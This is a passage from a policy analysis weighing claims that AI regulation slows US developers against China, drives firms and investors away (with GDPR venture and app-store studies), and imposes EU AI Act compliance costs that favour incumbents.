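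These figures probably overstate the loss. The reviews are voluntary, 30 days is a maximum, and a developer could run its own final tests during the same weeks. Chinese developers can train their own models on an American model's answers once it is on sale, so a later American release might delay them as well. The wait also gives trusted partners time to repair flaws before the release.

Slow reviewers could have the opposite effect. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. If officials could examine only one model at a time and took the full 30 days allowed for each, the six reviews would take 180 days. To keep up, they would have to rush their tests or let some models through unexamined.

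Developers also lose time to setbacks that regulation didn't cause. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If outside testing prevented one setback of that size, it could make up for a wait of 30 days or more. Nobody has shown that it would, but Trump's argument leaves out these setbacks by assuming that developers would run at full speed without rules.

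### China's own rules

China caught up in AI while regulating it heavily. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations and calls them the most extensive and burdensome in the world over the previous four years (*Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, 2026). The first rules, from 2021, covered recommendation algorithms, and the next covered deepfakes. The most important came in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and covered generative AI available to the public.

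Under the 2023 regulation, a company must register its model with the government and test it before release. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, from "incitement to subvert state power" to age discrimination, and the model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of them. Companies must also screen their training data in a similar way. The main purpose is censorship, though officials have since added rules on labelling AI-generated content, on psychological harm to users and on job losses.

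The regulation did slow companies down at first. Some waited several months for permission to release a model, and others looked at the requirements and gave up on generative AI in favour of industrial uses. China's best models were far behind American ones when the rules took effect in mid-2023, but the gap then shrank, even though it had seemed likely to grow. By early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had models good enough to cause American technology shares to lose hundreds of billions of dollars in value.

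Sheehan gives most of the credit for the recovery to researchers, capital and engineering, and doesn't claim that regulation caused it. He also thinks China limited the damage by passing narrow rules quickly, revising them often, and leaving details to technical standards that companies helped write. Regulators who understood little about algorithms in 2022 learned from years of meetings with the companies, and enforcement became more reasonable as a result.

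This is good evidence against the claim that no country can regulate AI before release and still compete. It can't show that the rules did little to hold back Chinese AI, because there is no unregulated China to compare with the real one. Without the rules, Chinese companies might have caught up a year earlier, and nobody knows what the firms that abandoned generative AI would have built. The United States had lighter rules and stayed ahead, as opponents of regulation would predict, but it also had several times as much computing power, so the comparison can't show whether the lighter rules made the difference.

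China's experience is most relevant to rules about release. A company waiting for permission to release one model could keep working on the next, which may be why delays of several months did so little lasting harm. Data screening also affected training, but the regulation didn't limit how much computing power a developer used or how fast it did research. Someone could accept everything Sheehan says and still oppose limits of that kind.

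### Chips matter more than rules

The largest measured difference between the United States and China is in computing power. Bogaart and her colleagues reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, or roughly seven to one. Wang gives the same ratio, and Parrack puts it at nine to one.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on each building, calculated how much heat these could remove, and from that inferred how much electricity the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Colossus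 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times that capacity.

Cottier and Bye's estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. If their figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger probably has between 3% and 12% of that site's capacity, with 7% as the best guess. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, which Cottier and Bye blame on American export controls. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) project that Huawei will produce only about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's immediate shortage is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026,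 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories produce more. Even with more memory, Huawei would face another problem, because Epoch AI also expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times to nine times over the same period.

China's chatbot rules don't explain this gap, and American testing laws would do little to close it. The export control on chips does help explain the gap, and it restricts what American companies may sell. People who oppose AI regulation because of China can consistently support that control, but they can't then claim that regulating American firms always helps China.

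Parrack concludes that the United States could afford to slow its research. He argues that its real advantage over China is several years' worth of computing power, not a few months of research. He supports slowing down on safety grounds and asks only whether it would be safe strategically. By his estimate, one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast once both have equally good models. The gain is smaller than 3.5 because researchers can't simply split a problem among more machines. If the estimate is right, a laboratory that stopped for 30 days would recover the lost ground in about 33 days:

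30 ÷ (1.9 − 1) ≈ 33 days

The second part of his case is about using AI. Suppose China has one unit of computing power and spends half of it on research. The United States, with nine units, could match that half unit and have 8.5 left to run AI workers in its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's 0.5.

Raschka's figures fit poorly with the claim about research speed. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. If American laboratories moved almost twice as fast, Chinese models should have fallen steadily further behind. The most likely explanation is that followers can copy. Parrack himself says that the American lead is "functionally illusory" if rivals can steal model weights, copy methods or train on American models' answers, and he wants laboratories to use a slower pace to improve their security. Copying also weakens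 the case for speed, because a laboratory gains little by hurrying if anyone can copy its work.

His argument also depends on computing power staying where it is. He considers whether export controls might fail, and whether China might pool its companies' computers while American companies keep theirs separate. Large exports of Nvidia chips to China would make the controls much more likely to fail. A country that wanted the freedom to slow down would therefore have good reason to keep its chip controls.

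### Is China racing to build general AI?

The most urgent version of the China argument is that whichever country reaches AGI first will dominate the other for good. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that China's leaders would recognize AGI's importance, and argued that the survival of free countries depended on beating China to it. If he is right, even a small delay might be intolerable.

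Transformer's article presents considerable evidence that Beijing has other priorities. The government's main AI strategy, AI+, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The national planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which changed whole economies over decades. The government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power for one large project. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, finds that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines.

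Chinese scientists also disagree about what AGI would require. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that building ever larger language models will achieve it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world.

But the heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) have all said that they want to build AGI. In its latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, China promises to "explore development paths" for general AI. The wording is cautious, but it puts the goal in the country's main planning document. Spending is a poor guide to intentions because Chinese companies can't buy the chips that an American-style effort would need. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on scale would make no sense for laboratories with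 so few chips and so little capital. If that explains China's restraint, it may end once the laboratories can get more of both.

Without a race to AGI, the most extreme reason for hurrying would disappear, but others would remain. GLM-5.3 could attack web browsers whether or not its makers were aiming at AGI. A government that sees AI as the next electricity still wants its companies to sell it to the world, which is the contest Sacks has in mind.

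American talk of a race may also influence what China does. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. In Washington, when Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation, the head of the American Edge Project accused American lawmakers of walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. The premise that American restraint would not bind China is true, as it is for any law that one country passes alone, but an agreement could bind both countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in the same period that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading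 the American side.

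## Do AI companies and investors leave places that regulate?

People who make the China argument usually assume that regulated developers stay where they are and fall behind, whereas the innovation flight argument is that the developers or their money will leave. Its proponents tend to combine four separate predictions: companies will move their headquarters, they will keep products off the local market, investors will put their money elsewhere, and fewer start-ups will form. Any one of these can happen without the others. For example, a company can stay in San Francisco and withhold a product from Germany, and investors can pull out of a country that no company has left.

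| Prediction | What would support it | What people mistake for support |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters move | A company moves its main office because of a law, and the move frees it from that law | A threat to move, or a move made for tax or other reasons |
| Products stay off the market | A product reaches similar countries on time but the regulated one late or never | A launch staggered by language, or delayed by some other law |
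| Investment shifts | Funding falls relative to similar places without the law | A fall that hit every country, or a gap that existed already |
| Fewer start-ups form | New companies or products become rarer than in a comparable market | Old or abandoned products disappearing |

### Threats to leave

On 24 May 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Sam Altman said OpenAI could "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Altman Warns*). Two days later he wrote that the company was "excited to continue to operate here" and had no plans to leave (DW, 2023, *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, had meanwhile said that lawmakers would not give in to blackmail. The Decoder (2023) wrote that Altman had only stated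 the obvious, since a company that cannot obey a law has to leave, and that OpenAI probably never meant to give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google.

OpenAI stayed after the Act became law, and by 2025 it was asking California to accept the EU's code of practice as proof of compliance. Its warning was conditional, so staying doesn't make it false, but it does show that a threat to leave is poor evidence of what a company will do. Lawmakers may also weaken a bill to avoid the risk, so a threat can work even if the company never carries it out.

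In an August 2024 letter about SB 1047, OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California, but it did not say that it would leave itself. Senator Scott Wiener called the claim that companies would flee a "tired argument", because the bill would bind any business that offered its services to Californians, wherever it was based (Brice, 2024, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*).

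This answers the prediction about headquarters well, but it makes the prediction about products more plausible, because a company would have to stop serving Californians to escape such a law. It also doesn't show what investors would do. Goldman (2024) reported in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that a16z had predicted a "chilling effect" on AI investment, and investors can be put off by fear of stricter future laws as well as by the current one.

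Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, argued in CalMatters' *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point* that the threats were exaggerated, since a start-up has a better chance of huge success in Silicon Valley than anywhere else in the country. Gandhi gave no figures, and Newsom vetoed the bill, so the threats were never tested.

### AI products withheld from Europe

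The evidence that companies withhold products is much better. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 and to about 180 countries and territories in May, but to none in the EU until July. Ireland's data protection regulator had said in June that Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Apple released Apple Intelligence on American iPhones in October 2024 and on European ones the following spring. Meta went further with its Llama 3.2 models, released in September 2024, by not licensing people and companies based in the EU to use the versions that handle images.

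The AI Act explains little of this, and it was still a draft when Google held Bard back. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, and it offered the same features in English on European Macs, which that law did not cover. Axios reported in July 2024 that Meta's complaint was about training models on Europeans' data under the EU's privacy law. Meta still planned to release its models in Britain, which has nearly the same privacy law, because it found British regulators more predictable. So at least for Meta, uncertainty about enforcement mattered more than the wording of the rules.

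Most users had to wait several months. Meta's exclusion was more serious for European developers, who could not lawfully build on a free model that their competitors abroad were using. The delays also had some benefit, because by the time Bard reached the EU, Google had told users more about how it handled their data and given them more control over it.

### Venture investment after the GDPR

The strongest evidence that regulation drives money away comes from the same privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It requires informed consent for much data collection, gives people the right to see and delete their data, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue.

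Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after enforcement began. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in America from the change in Europe:

effect = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before)

Anything that affects both markets equally, such as a worldwide fall in share prices, cancels out. The method assumes that the two markets would have kept moving in parallel without the law. That can't be proved, but the three economists later reported no noticeable difference between the two markets' trends before 2016.

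They and their co-authors have returned to the question several times, with more data and different comparisons.

| Version | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 working paper | EU and US, July 2017 to September 2018 | 17.6% fewer weekly deals, and 39.6% less money in the average deal |
| 2021 published article | EU and US, January 2014 to April 2019 | 26.1% fewer monthly deals |
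| June 2025 paper | Deals led by American and by European investors, 2014 to 2019 | 20.6% fewer EU deals led by Americans; 13.0% fewer led by Europeans, which could be chance |
| Later revision | Industries that depend more and less on data, in Europe and the US | 19.2% fewer funding rounds with American but no EU investors in data-dependent European industries |

The pattern in the 2021 results makes the GDPR a credible cause. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), deals fell by about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and by 30.3% for companies up to three years old, which can least afford lawyers. A comparison with the rest of the world instead of the United States gave similar results. Deals with consumer-facing companies had already dropped after the EU adopted the law in 2016, as one would expect if investors were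 anticipating enforcement. The effect was largest in the first six months of enforcement, but some of it lasted into 2019.

Investors also had reason to expect lower returns. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, cites a study that found a 12% fall in page views and online sales revenue after the GDPR took effect.

### What the investment figures leave open

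These percentages describe Europe relative to somewhere else, so they can show a loss even when European deals increased. If monthly deals rose from 100 to 105 in Europe and from 100 to 130 in America, the method would count that as a 19% loss for Europe.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this mistake within months. ITIF (2018) said that venture capital invested in EU technology firms had "fallen by more than 50 percent" since the GDPR. The figure appears to come from multiplying the working paper's two results, since 82.4% as many deals at 60.4% of the size is just under 50% of the money. But the paper measured a shortfall relative to the United States, not a fall in EU investment, and its data covered only about four months of enforcement.

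Comparing Europe with America overstates Europe's loss if money moves from Europe to America. If each had 100 deals and ten of Europe's went to America instead, the totals would be 90 and 110. Europe would appear to have lost 18% when it had really lost 10%. The economists wrote, in a passage quoted in MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*, that they could not tell whether the missing money had gone to American ventures or whether investors had become reluctant to invest anywhere. A comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result, which makes a large distortion less likely, unless money moved there too.

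Their later work focuses more on which investors pulled back. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) reported that EU companies got 22.2% fewer deals from foreign investors but only 12.1% fewer from domestic investors. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, June 2025) found that the probability of a deal combining American and European investors rose by about 37%. Americans often stayed in the market but let a European partner lead, presumably because the partner knew the local regulators better. This made up for part of the loss.

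The later revision, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), addresses another weakness in the original design. Other events around 2018, including a large American corporate tax cut, might have favoured America over Europe. The revision therefore measures the gap between industries that depend heavily on data and those that don't, and compares how that gap changed in Europe and in America. A tax cut that helped all American industries alike would not affect this comparison. The remaining 19.2% decline is the most convincing figure in the series, but it covers only one type of deal, so it does not mean that European start-ups as a whole lost a fifth of their funding.

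None of these studies shows companies moving abroad. The June 2025 paper only suggests that promising start-ups may move in the long run to find better financing. The best evidence about new companies is a 17.8% fall in first funding rounds, which is an imperfect measure because many founders start without venture capital.

The economists also did not claim that every law would have this effect. They pointed out that California's privacy law lets companies collect data unless a customer objects, whereas the GDPR generally requires agreement first, and warned that such differences may matter a great deal. They did think governments could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country might gain investment by keeping its own rules lax even if all of them would be better off with strict ones. That possibility is as much a reason for countries to adopt common rules as to adopt weak ones.

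### Did the GDPR kill a third of apps?

The most dramatic claim about the GDPR is that it caused about a third of available Android apps to leave the Google Play Store. The claim comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in the store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The store had 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a million of them during 2018. The paper also finds that the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2%.

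Losing old apps that nobody uses matters little, and the paper's more important argument is about the apps that developers never launched. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages marginal projects will also prevent some successful ones. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total number of new apps. From this, Janßen and colleagues estimated that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the value they got from the app market. The estimate leaves out any benefit from better privacy.

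Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns of the University of Oxford replied in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (2022) that the study had mostly measured Google's removal of outdated apps. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove apps whose developers had not updated them for recent versions of Android. In ten years it had never removed apps on that scale. On one day in late March 2018, nearly two months before enforcement of the GDPR began, the store lost 116,654 apps. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number in its store held steady in the quarter when enforcement began and fell by about 3% in the next. Europe also supplied less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, so it would be odd for a European law to eliminate a third of the apps.

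This is a strong objection to the figure for exits. Janßen and colleagues considered changes in Google's policies and decided that the dates did not fit, but Kollnig and Binns say the team missed the clean-up. Some of the apps Google removed had no privacy policy, and the coming law may have encouraged Google to remove them, so separating the two causes would require data that only Google has.

The objection is weaker against the figure for new apps. Kollnig and Binns suggested that stricter review by Google had kept out copycats, but the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's decisions had no effect. The study has no comparison group of unregulated apps, because the GDPR applies to any developer with users in the EU, and a maturing app business might have slowed down anyway. The number of new apps began to fall on both stores in 2017. Developers may have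 been preparing for the law or losing interest for other reasons.

A survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019 gives more direct evidence. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey shows that the GDPR ended some products, but it can't support a figure like a third of apps, because it counted developers rather than apps and missed developers who had gone out of business. ITIF (2022) nevertheless repeated the claim that the law had forced more than a third of apps out of the store.

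### Bradford's explanation for Europe's lag

Vice President Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that regulation had made the EU "late to the race" in AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). European companies do lag behind American ones, making up less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest online platforms, compared with 73% for American companies.

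Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, makes the fullest case against blaming regulation for this gap. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) gives four other causes. Europe's digital market is still divided along national lines, which makes it hard for a company to grow across the continent. Its capital markets are underdeveloped. Harsh bankruptcy laws punish founders who fail, so fewer people risk starting a company. And the EU has no active policy to attract skilled immigrants, who have been very important to American technology companies.

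Bradford accepts that the GDPR was costly for small firms, and cites both the app study and the venture research. She also argues that regulation can encourage innovation. After Apple began asking iPhone users in 2021 whether they wanted apps to track them, Meta lost billions of dollars in advertising revenue while Apple's rose sharply. But as Bradford acknowledges, Apple made that change as a business strategy and not only in response to European law, so it is better evidence that companies can profit from offering privacy than that the economic benefits of regulation cover its costs.

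*The Effect of Antitrust Enforcement on Venture Capital Investments* (2023) better supports the idea that law can attract investment. When American antitrust officials closed field offices, venture funding for start-ups in the affected areas fell, especially in industries dominated by a few large firms. Investors seem to have valued the protection from bullying by incumbents. An AI safety law offers start-ups no such protection, so the result doesn't directly apply to one, but it does rule out the claim that investors always prefer less enforcement.

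The timing of Europe's digital laws partly supports Bradford's view that four other causes explain its lag. Amazon, Google and Facebook were giants before the GDPR existed, and American companies were already investing six times as much in AI as European ones before the AI Act became law. But the legal scholars Anupam Chander and Tal Zarsky, whom Bradford sets out to answer, blame older European rules. Europe had a data protection directive from 1995, while American law shielded websites from liability for what their users posted. Bradford doesn't show that these differences had no effect, which would require comparing places with similar capital, bankruptcy and immigration laws but different digital rules.

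Her argument is compatible with the venture studies because it addresses a gap that was already decades old by 2018, while they address a drop that year. Europe's bankruptcy laws did not suddenly change in May 2018, so they can't explain why investment fell behind then.

A rough calculation suggests how much each matters. Venture investment has averaged about 0.2% of GDP in the EU over the past decade and 0.7% in the United States, according to the June 2025 paper by Jia and colleagues. Suppose the GDPR reduced European investment by 26%, in line with the 2021 estimate for deals. Without the law, investment would have been:

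0.2% ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.27% of GDP

That would close about a seventh of the gap. Even if the law had halved investment, as ITIF claims, the figure without the law would be 0.4%, leaving three-fifths of the gap. This is only a rough guide, because the average includes years before the GDPR and the calculation ignores any effect of older laws. It fits Bradford's view that most of the gap has other causes, but it does not support the stronger claim that digital regulation costs Europe nothing.

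The causes also make each other worse. Foreign investors pulled back most from the EU after 2018, and Europe needs them because it has few large funds of its own. Since 2013, the US has had 137 venture funds of more than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. A country with more domestic capital could pass the same law and lose less investment. This may be why Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness blamed both weak venture capital and regulation.

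Bradford wrote in 2024 that it was too early to draw conclusions about the effects of AI regulation. Some evidence has since come from California.

### California since SB 53

California's frontier safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are still headquartered in San Francisco, and Google and Meta in Silicon Valley. OpenAI, which had warned of departures in 2024, asked the state this year to strengthen the law.

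The nearest thing to a departure is xAI, the developer of Grok, which became part of the Texas company SpaceX in February. But Elon Musk had announced SpaceX's move out of California in July 2024, before SB 53 existed, citing a state law about schools and pupils' gender identity. Nothing about the merger suggests that SB 53 caused it, although a count of headquarters could list xAI as a loss for California after the law.

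Investors have not avoided companies that SB 53 covers. Anthropic, a Californian developer subject to the law, sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. The share price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

The law may still have affected the price. If obeying SB 53 cost Anthropic $1 billion in total, an improbably large sum for publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents, that would be less than 0.06% of the company's value. Its shares moved by hundreds of times as much in a day. Investors were so eager to buy into AI companies in 2026 that they would probably have bought the shares under a much more burdensome law too.

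SB 53 is a weak test for other reasons. Its full duties apply only to large frontier developers, so it gives an ordinary start-up almost no reason to leave. New York and Illinois have their own frontier safety laws, so a developer would gain little by moving there. And Anthropic's investors were buying into a company already established in San Francisco, while the prediction about start-ups concerns founders who haven't yet chosen a city. The first year of SB 53 is good evidence against the claim that any AI safety law will empty California of developers, but it provides very little evidence about what SB 1047 would have done, and even less about the effects of a law as broad as the GDPR.

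Colorado's AI law is broader than SB 53. It covers companies that make or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending, including many that do not develop frontier models. The best candidate for a company that left because of the law is Palantir, a data analytics company, which announced in February 2026, without giving a reason, that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. The law had not yet taken effect, and it applies to companies that do business in Colorado wherever they are based, so moving would not have freed Palantir from duties towards people there. Palantir may still have disliked the state's politics, including its approach to AI. But it had also moved from California to Denver in 2020, when neither state had such a law.

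## Do AI rules cost too much and protect the largest companies?

Companies that stay where they are after a law passes still have to pay to comply with it. Opponents of AI regulation say that small companies can't afford this, and that large ones support regulation for that reason. There is real evidence for the first claim under the EU's AI Act, which covers many ordinary products, but much less under American frontier laws, which mostly exempt small companies. Most large companies lobbied against SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with the second claim.

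### Where the €31 billion figure came from

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Three months later the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF, estimated that the law would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%.

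The Center took its figures from research that the Commission had ordered from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, started with a typical AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They priced five requirements, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. A company that did none of this already would spend €10,977 a year on staff time and €18,300 on extra employees, data and security tests:

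(€10,977 + €18,300) ÷ €170,000 ≈ 17%

In their higher forecast, the EU would spend about €182 billion on AI between 2021 and 2025. Applying the 17% to all of it gives the Center's total:

17.2% × €182 billion ≈ €31 billion

CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that this calculation was wrong. The Act's main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides who gets into a university, and many companies already do part of what it requires. The table adds up the yearly figures from Renda and colleagues, changing one assumption at a time.

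| Assumption | EU cost, 2021–25 |
|---|---|
| Every AI system bears the full cost | €31.3 billion |
| Companies also get credit for what they already do | €24.2 billion |
| Only 10% of systems are high-risk | €2.4 billion |
| High-risk systems also need outside certification | €4.4 billion |

The total cost depends far more on the share of systems that are high-risk than on anything else. Mueller agreed, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). The 10% figure was an assumption, and Renda and colleagues said the true share was unknown. The Commission expected between 5% and 15%, which would put the total, including certification, between €2.2 billion and €6.6 billion.

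The Center counted more than a third of the economy as high-risk because it classified whole sectors. The Act instead classifies uses of AI, so a school's timetabling software isn't high-risk just because a school uses it. Even if 35% of AI systems were high-risk, the method in the table's last row would give about €15 billion, half the Center's figure.

The weakest part of CEPS's reply is its deduction for what companies already do. Nobody had measured this, so Renda and colleagues ranked industries by how heavily they used data, assumed that the best-prepared one would avoid half the cost, and scaled the others accordingly. The assumption is also a problem for defenders of the law. If companies avoid the cost of a rule because they already follow it, the rule changes little about what they do, so most of the benefit has to come from the companies that pay the full cost.

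Other errors could make the total too low or too high. Most experts at a workshop for the study thought its labour cost of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists, and the total leaves out legal advice and the cost of waiting for certification. But the Act lets the makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems do their own assessments, so much of the certification cost won't arise. Using the lower market forecast would more than halve the first figure in the table. A later UK government evidence paper criticised the study for covering only compliance costs and not considering higher prices for consumers or any gain in their trust.

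A few billion euros over five years is therefore a rough but reasonable forecast. The Center's figure of €31 billion is for a law that regulates every AI system as high-risk, which the Commission never proposed.

### What a small company would pay

The Center's figure for small companies is more accurate than its total. The Center said one high-risk product could cost a company up to €400,000, mostly because the Act requires a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures, checks and records that control how the company makes its products.

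Renda and colleagues based their estimate on interviews with a specialist in health software at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees and one medical device. Setting up the system, having it audited and certifying the device would cost between €193,000 and €330,050, and keeping the system running would cost another €71,400 a year. CEPS complained that the Center had "probably simply added" €330,050 and €71,400. But the study also adds the yearly cost to the setup costs, giving a first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450. The Center had quoted the top of that range, which is for a company that starts with no such system.

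Its warning that compliance would take 40% of a small company's profits is more misleading. The calculation assumes a turnover of €10 million and a profit margin of 10%, or €1 million in profit. On the same assumptions, compliance would take about 7% of profits each year after the first. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, repeated the 40% figure in his paper on the Act.

Commission staff said that most companies making AI already had quality management systems, so counting the full cost of setting one up would be misleading. Most established manufacturers may have one, but Renda and colleagues thought small companies were less likely to. A company with 50 employees would pay €159,000 to €202,000 to upgrade an existing system and bring one product to market, or €216,000 to €319,000 if it had no system.

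Some of these costs don't depend on a company's size. Renda and colleagues treated all the yearly running costs and half of most set-up and certification costs as fixed, and assumed the rest grew in proportion to the number of employees. Their formula gives the following upper estimates for a company with no existing system.

| Employees | First-year cost | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | €252,000 | €25,200 |
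| 50 | €319,000 | €6,400 |
| 100 | €401,000 | €4,000 |

The even split is a guess, but a ten-person company would clearly pay much more per employee than a larger one, and more than the €170,000 it might have spent developing the product. Renda and colleagues warned that the expense could become "an entry barrier", though they expected only a moderate effect on small companies' survival if the rules covered high-risk systems alone. The final Act lets companies with fewer than ten employees meet parts of the requirement more simply.

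### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Industry groups still treat the 2021 forecasts as established costs. In March 2026 Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, asked the EU to postpone and narrow the Act. Her *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (2026) repeated the 40% and 20% warnings, but it also gave DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year. At that rate the Act would take more than nine years to cost €31 billion. The estimate is less than a third of the €10.9 billion the Center forecast for 2025, and about twice the comparable figure from Renda and colleagues.

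Bonefeld-Dahl also wrote that a company with 50 employees would face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000. The lower figure matches the study's highest estimate for a company of that size with no quality management system. But she was writing about makers of machinery and medical devices, and most established medical device companies have such a system. The upper figure seems to combine three amounts from a 2025 study by the German AI Association, one of which is a yearly operating cost of €300,000. If so, it is a mistake to call the whole sum an initial cost, especially since she listed continuing costs of up to €150,000 a year separately.

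All of these are forecasts, because the high-risk duties had not yet taken effect when she wrote. Her most useful evidence is about cancelled projects. One manufacturer's production line kept stopping at night because animals set off its safety barriers. The company developed an AI camera to tell people from other objects, but abandoned it after looking at what the Act would require. DIGITALEUROPE doesn't name the company or say what compliance would have cost, so nobody can check the story. But an abandoned product has no compliance cost, so a low total can leave out the most serious damage. Renda and colleagues made the same point about small companies that avoid regulated products.

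Even measured costs can be hard to interpret. One survey on the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, found that 18% of small businesses had spent more than €50,000 on it. Another, by DataGrail, which sells privacy software, found that 74% of small and medium-sized businesses had spent more than $100,000. Surveys of the AI Act will need to separate the spending the law causes from what companies would have spent anyway.

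### From a Utah insurance dispute to an "OPEC of AI"

The claim that large companies want such costs is older than the AI debate. In *How ‘Regulatory Capture’ Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers*, Andreessen (2014) accused Utah of protecting established businesses by trying to ban Zenefits, a start-up that gave away personnel software and made money selling insurance. His firm, a16z, had invested in Zenefits.

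Andreessen applied the argument to AI in June 2023, a month after Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress for regulation. He warned of chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", according to Fortune (2023). Altman had told lawmakers that he didn't want to slow down small start-ups or open-source projects, but that they would still have to "comply with things".

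Andreessen made a stronger comparison in July 2024, on the podcast where he endorsed Donald Trump. He said President Biden's executive order would create "an OPEC of AI", Fortune reported. OPEC is a group of oil-exporting countries that tries to raise prices by limiting production. The order required developers to report on their largest models, but it didn't limit how many models anyone could build, so the comparison works only as a prediction about later rules.

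On the same podcast, Ben Horowitz called Trump the right choice for "Little Tech", a16z's name for start-ups. The firm has since built its AI policy around them. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, said on a16z's podcast that many of the firm's start-ups have no general counsel, head of policy or head of communications. A large company has departments to handle new laws, while a start-up may have to take an engineer off its product to comply.

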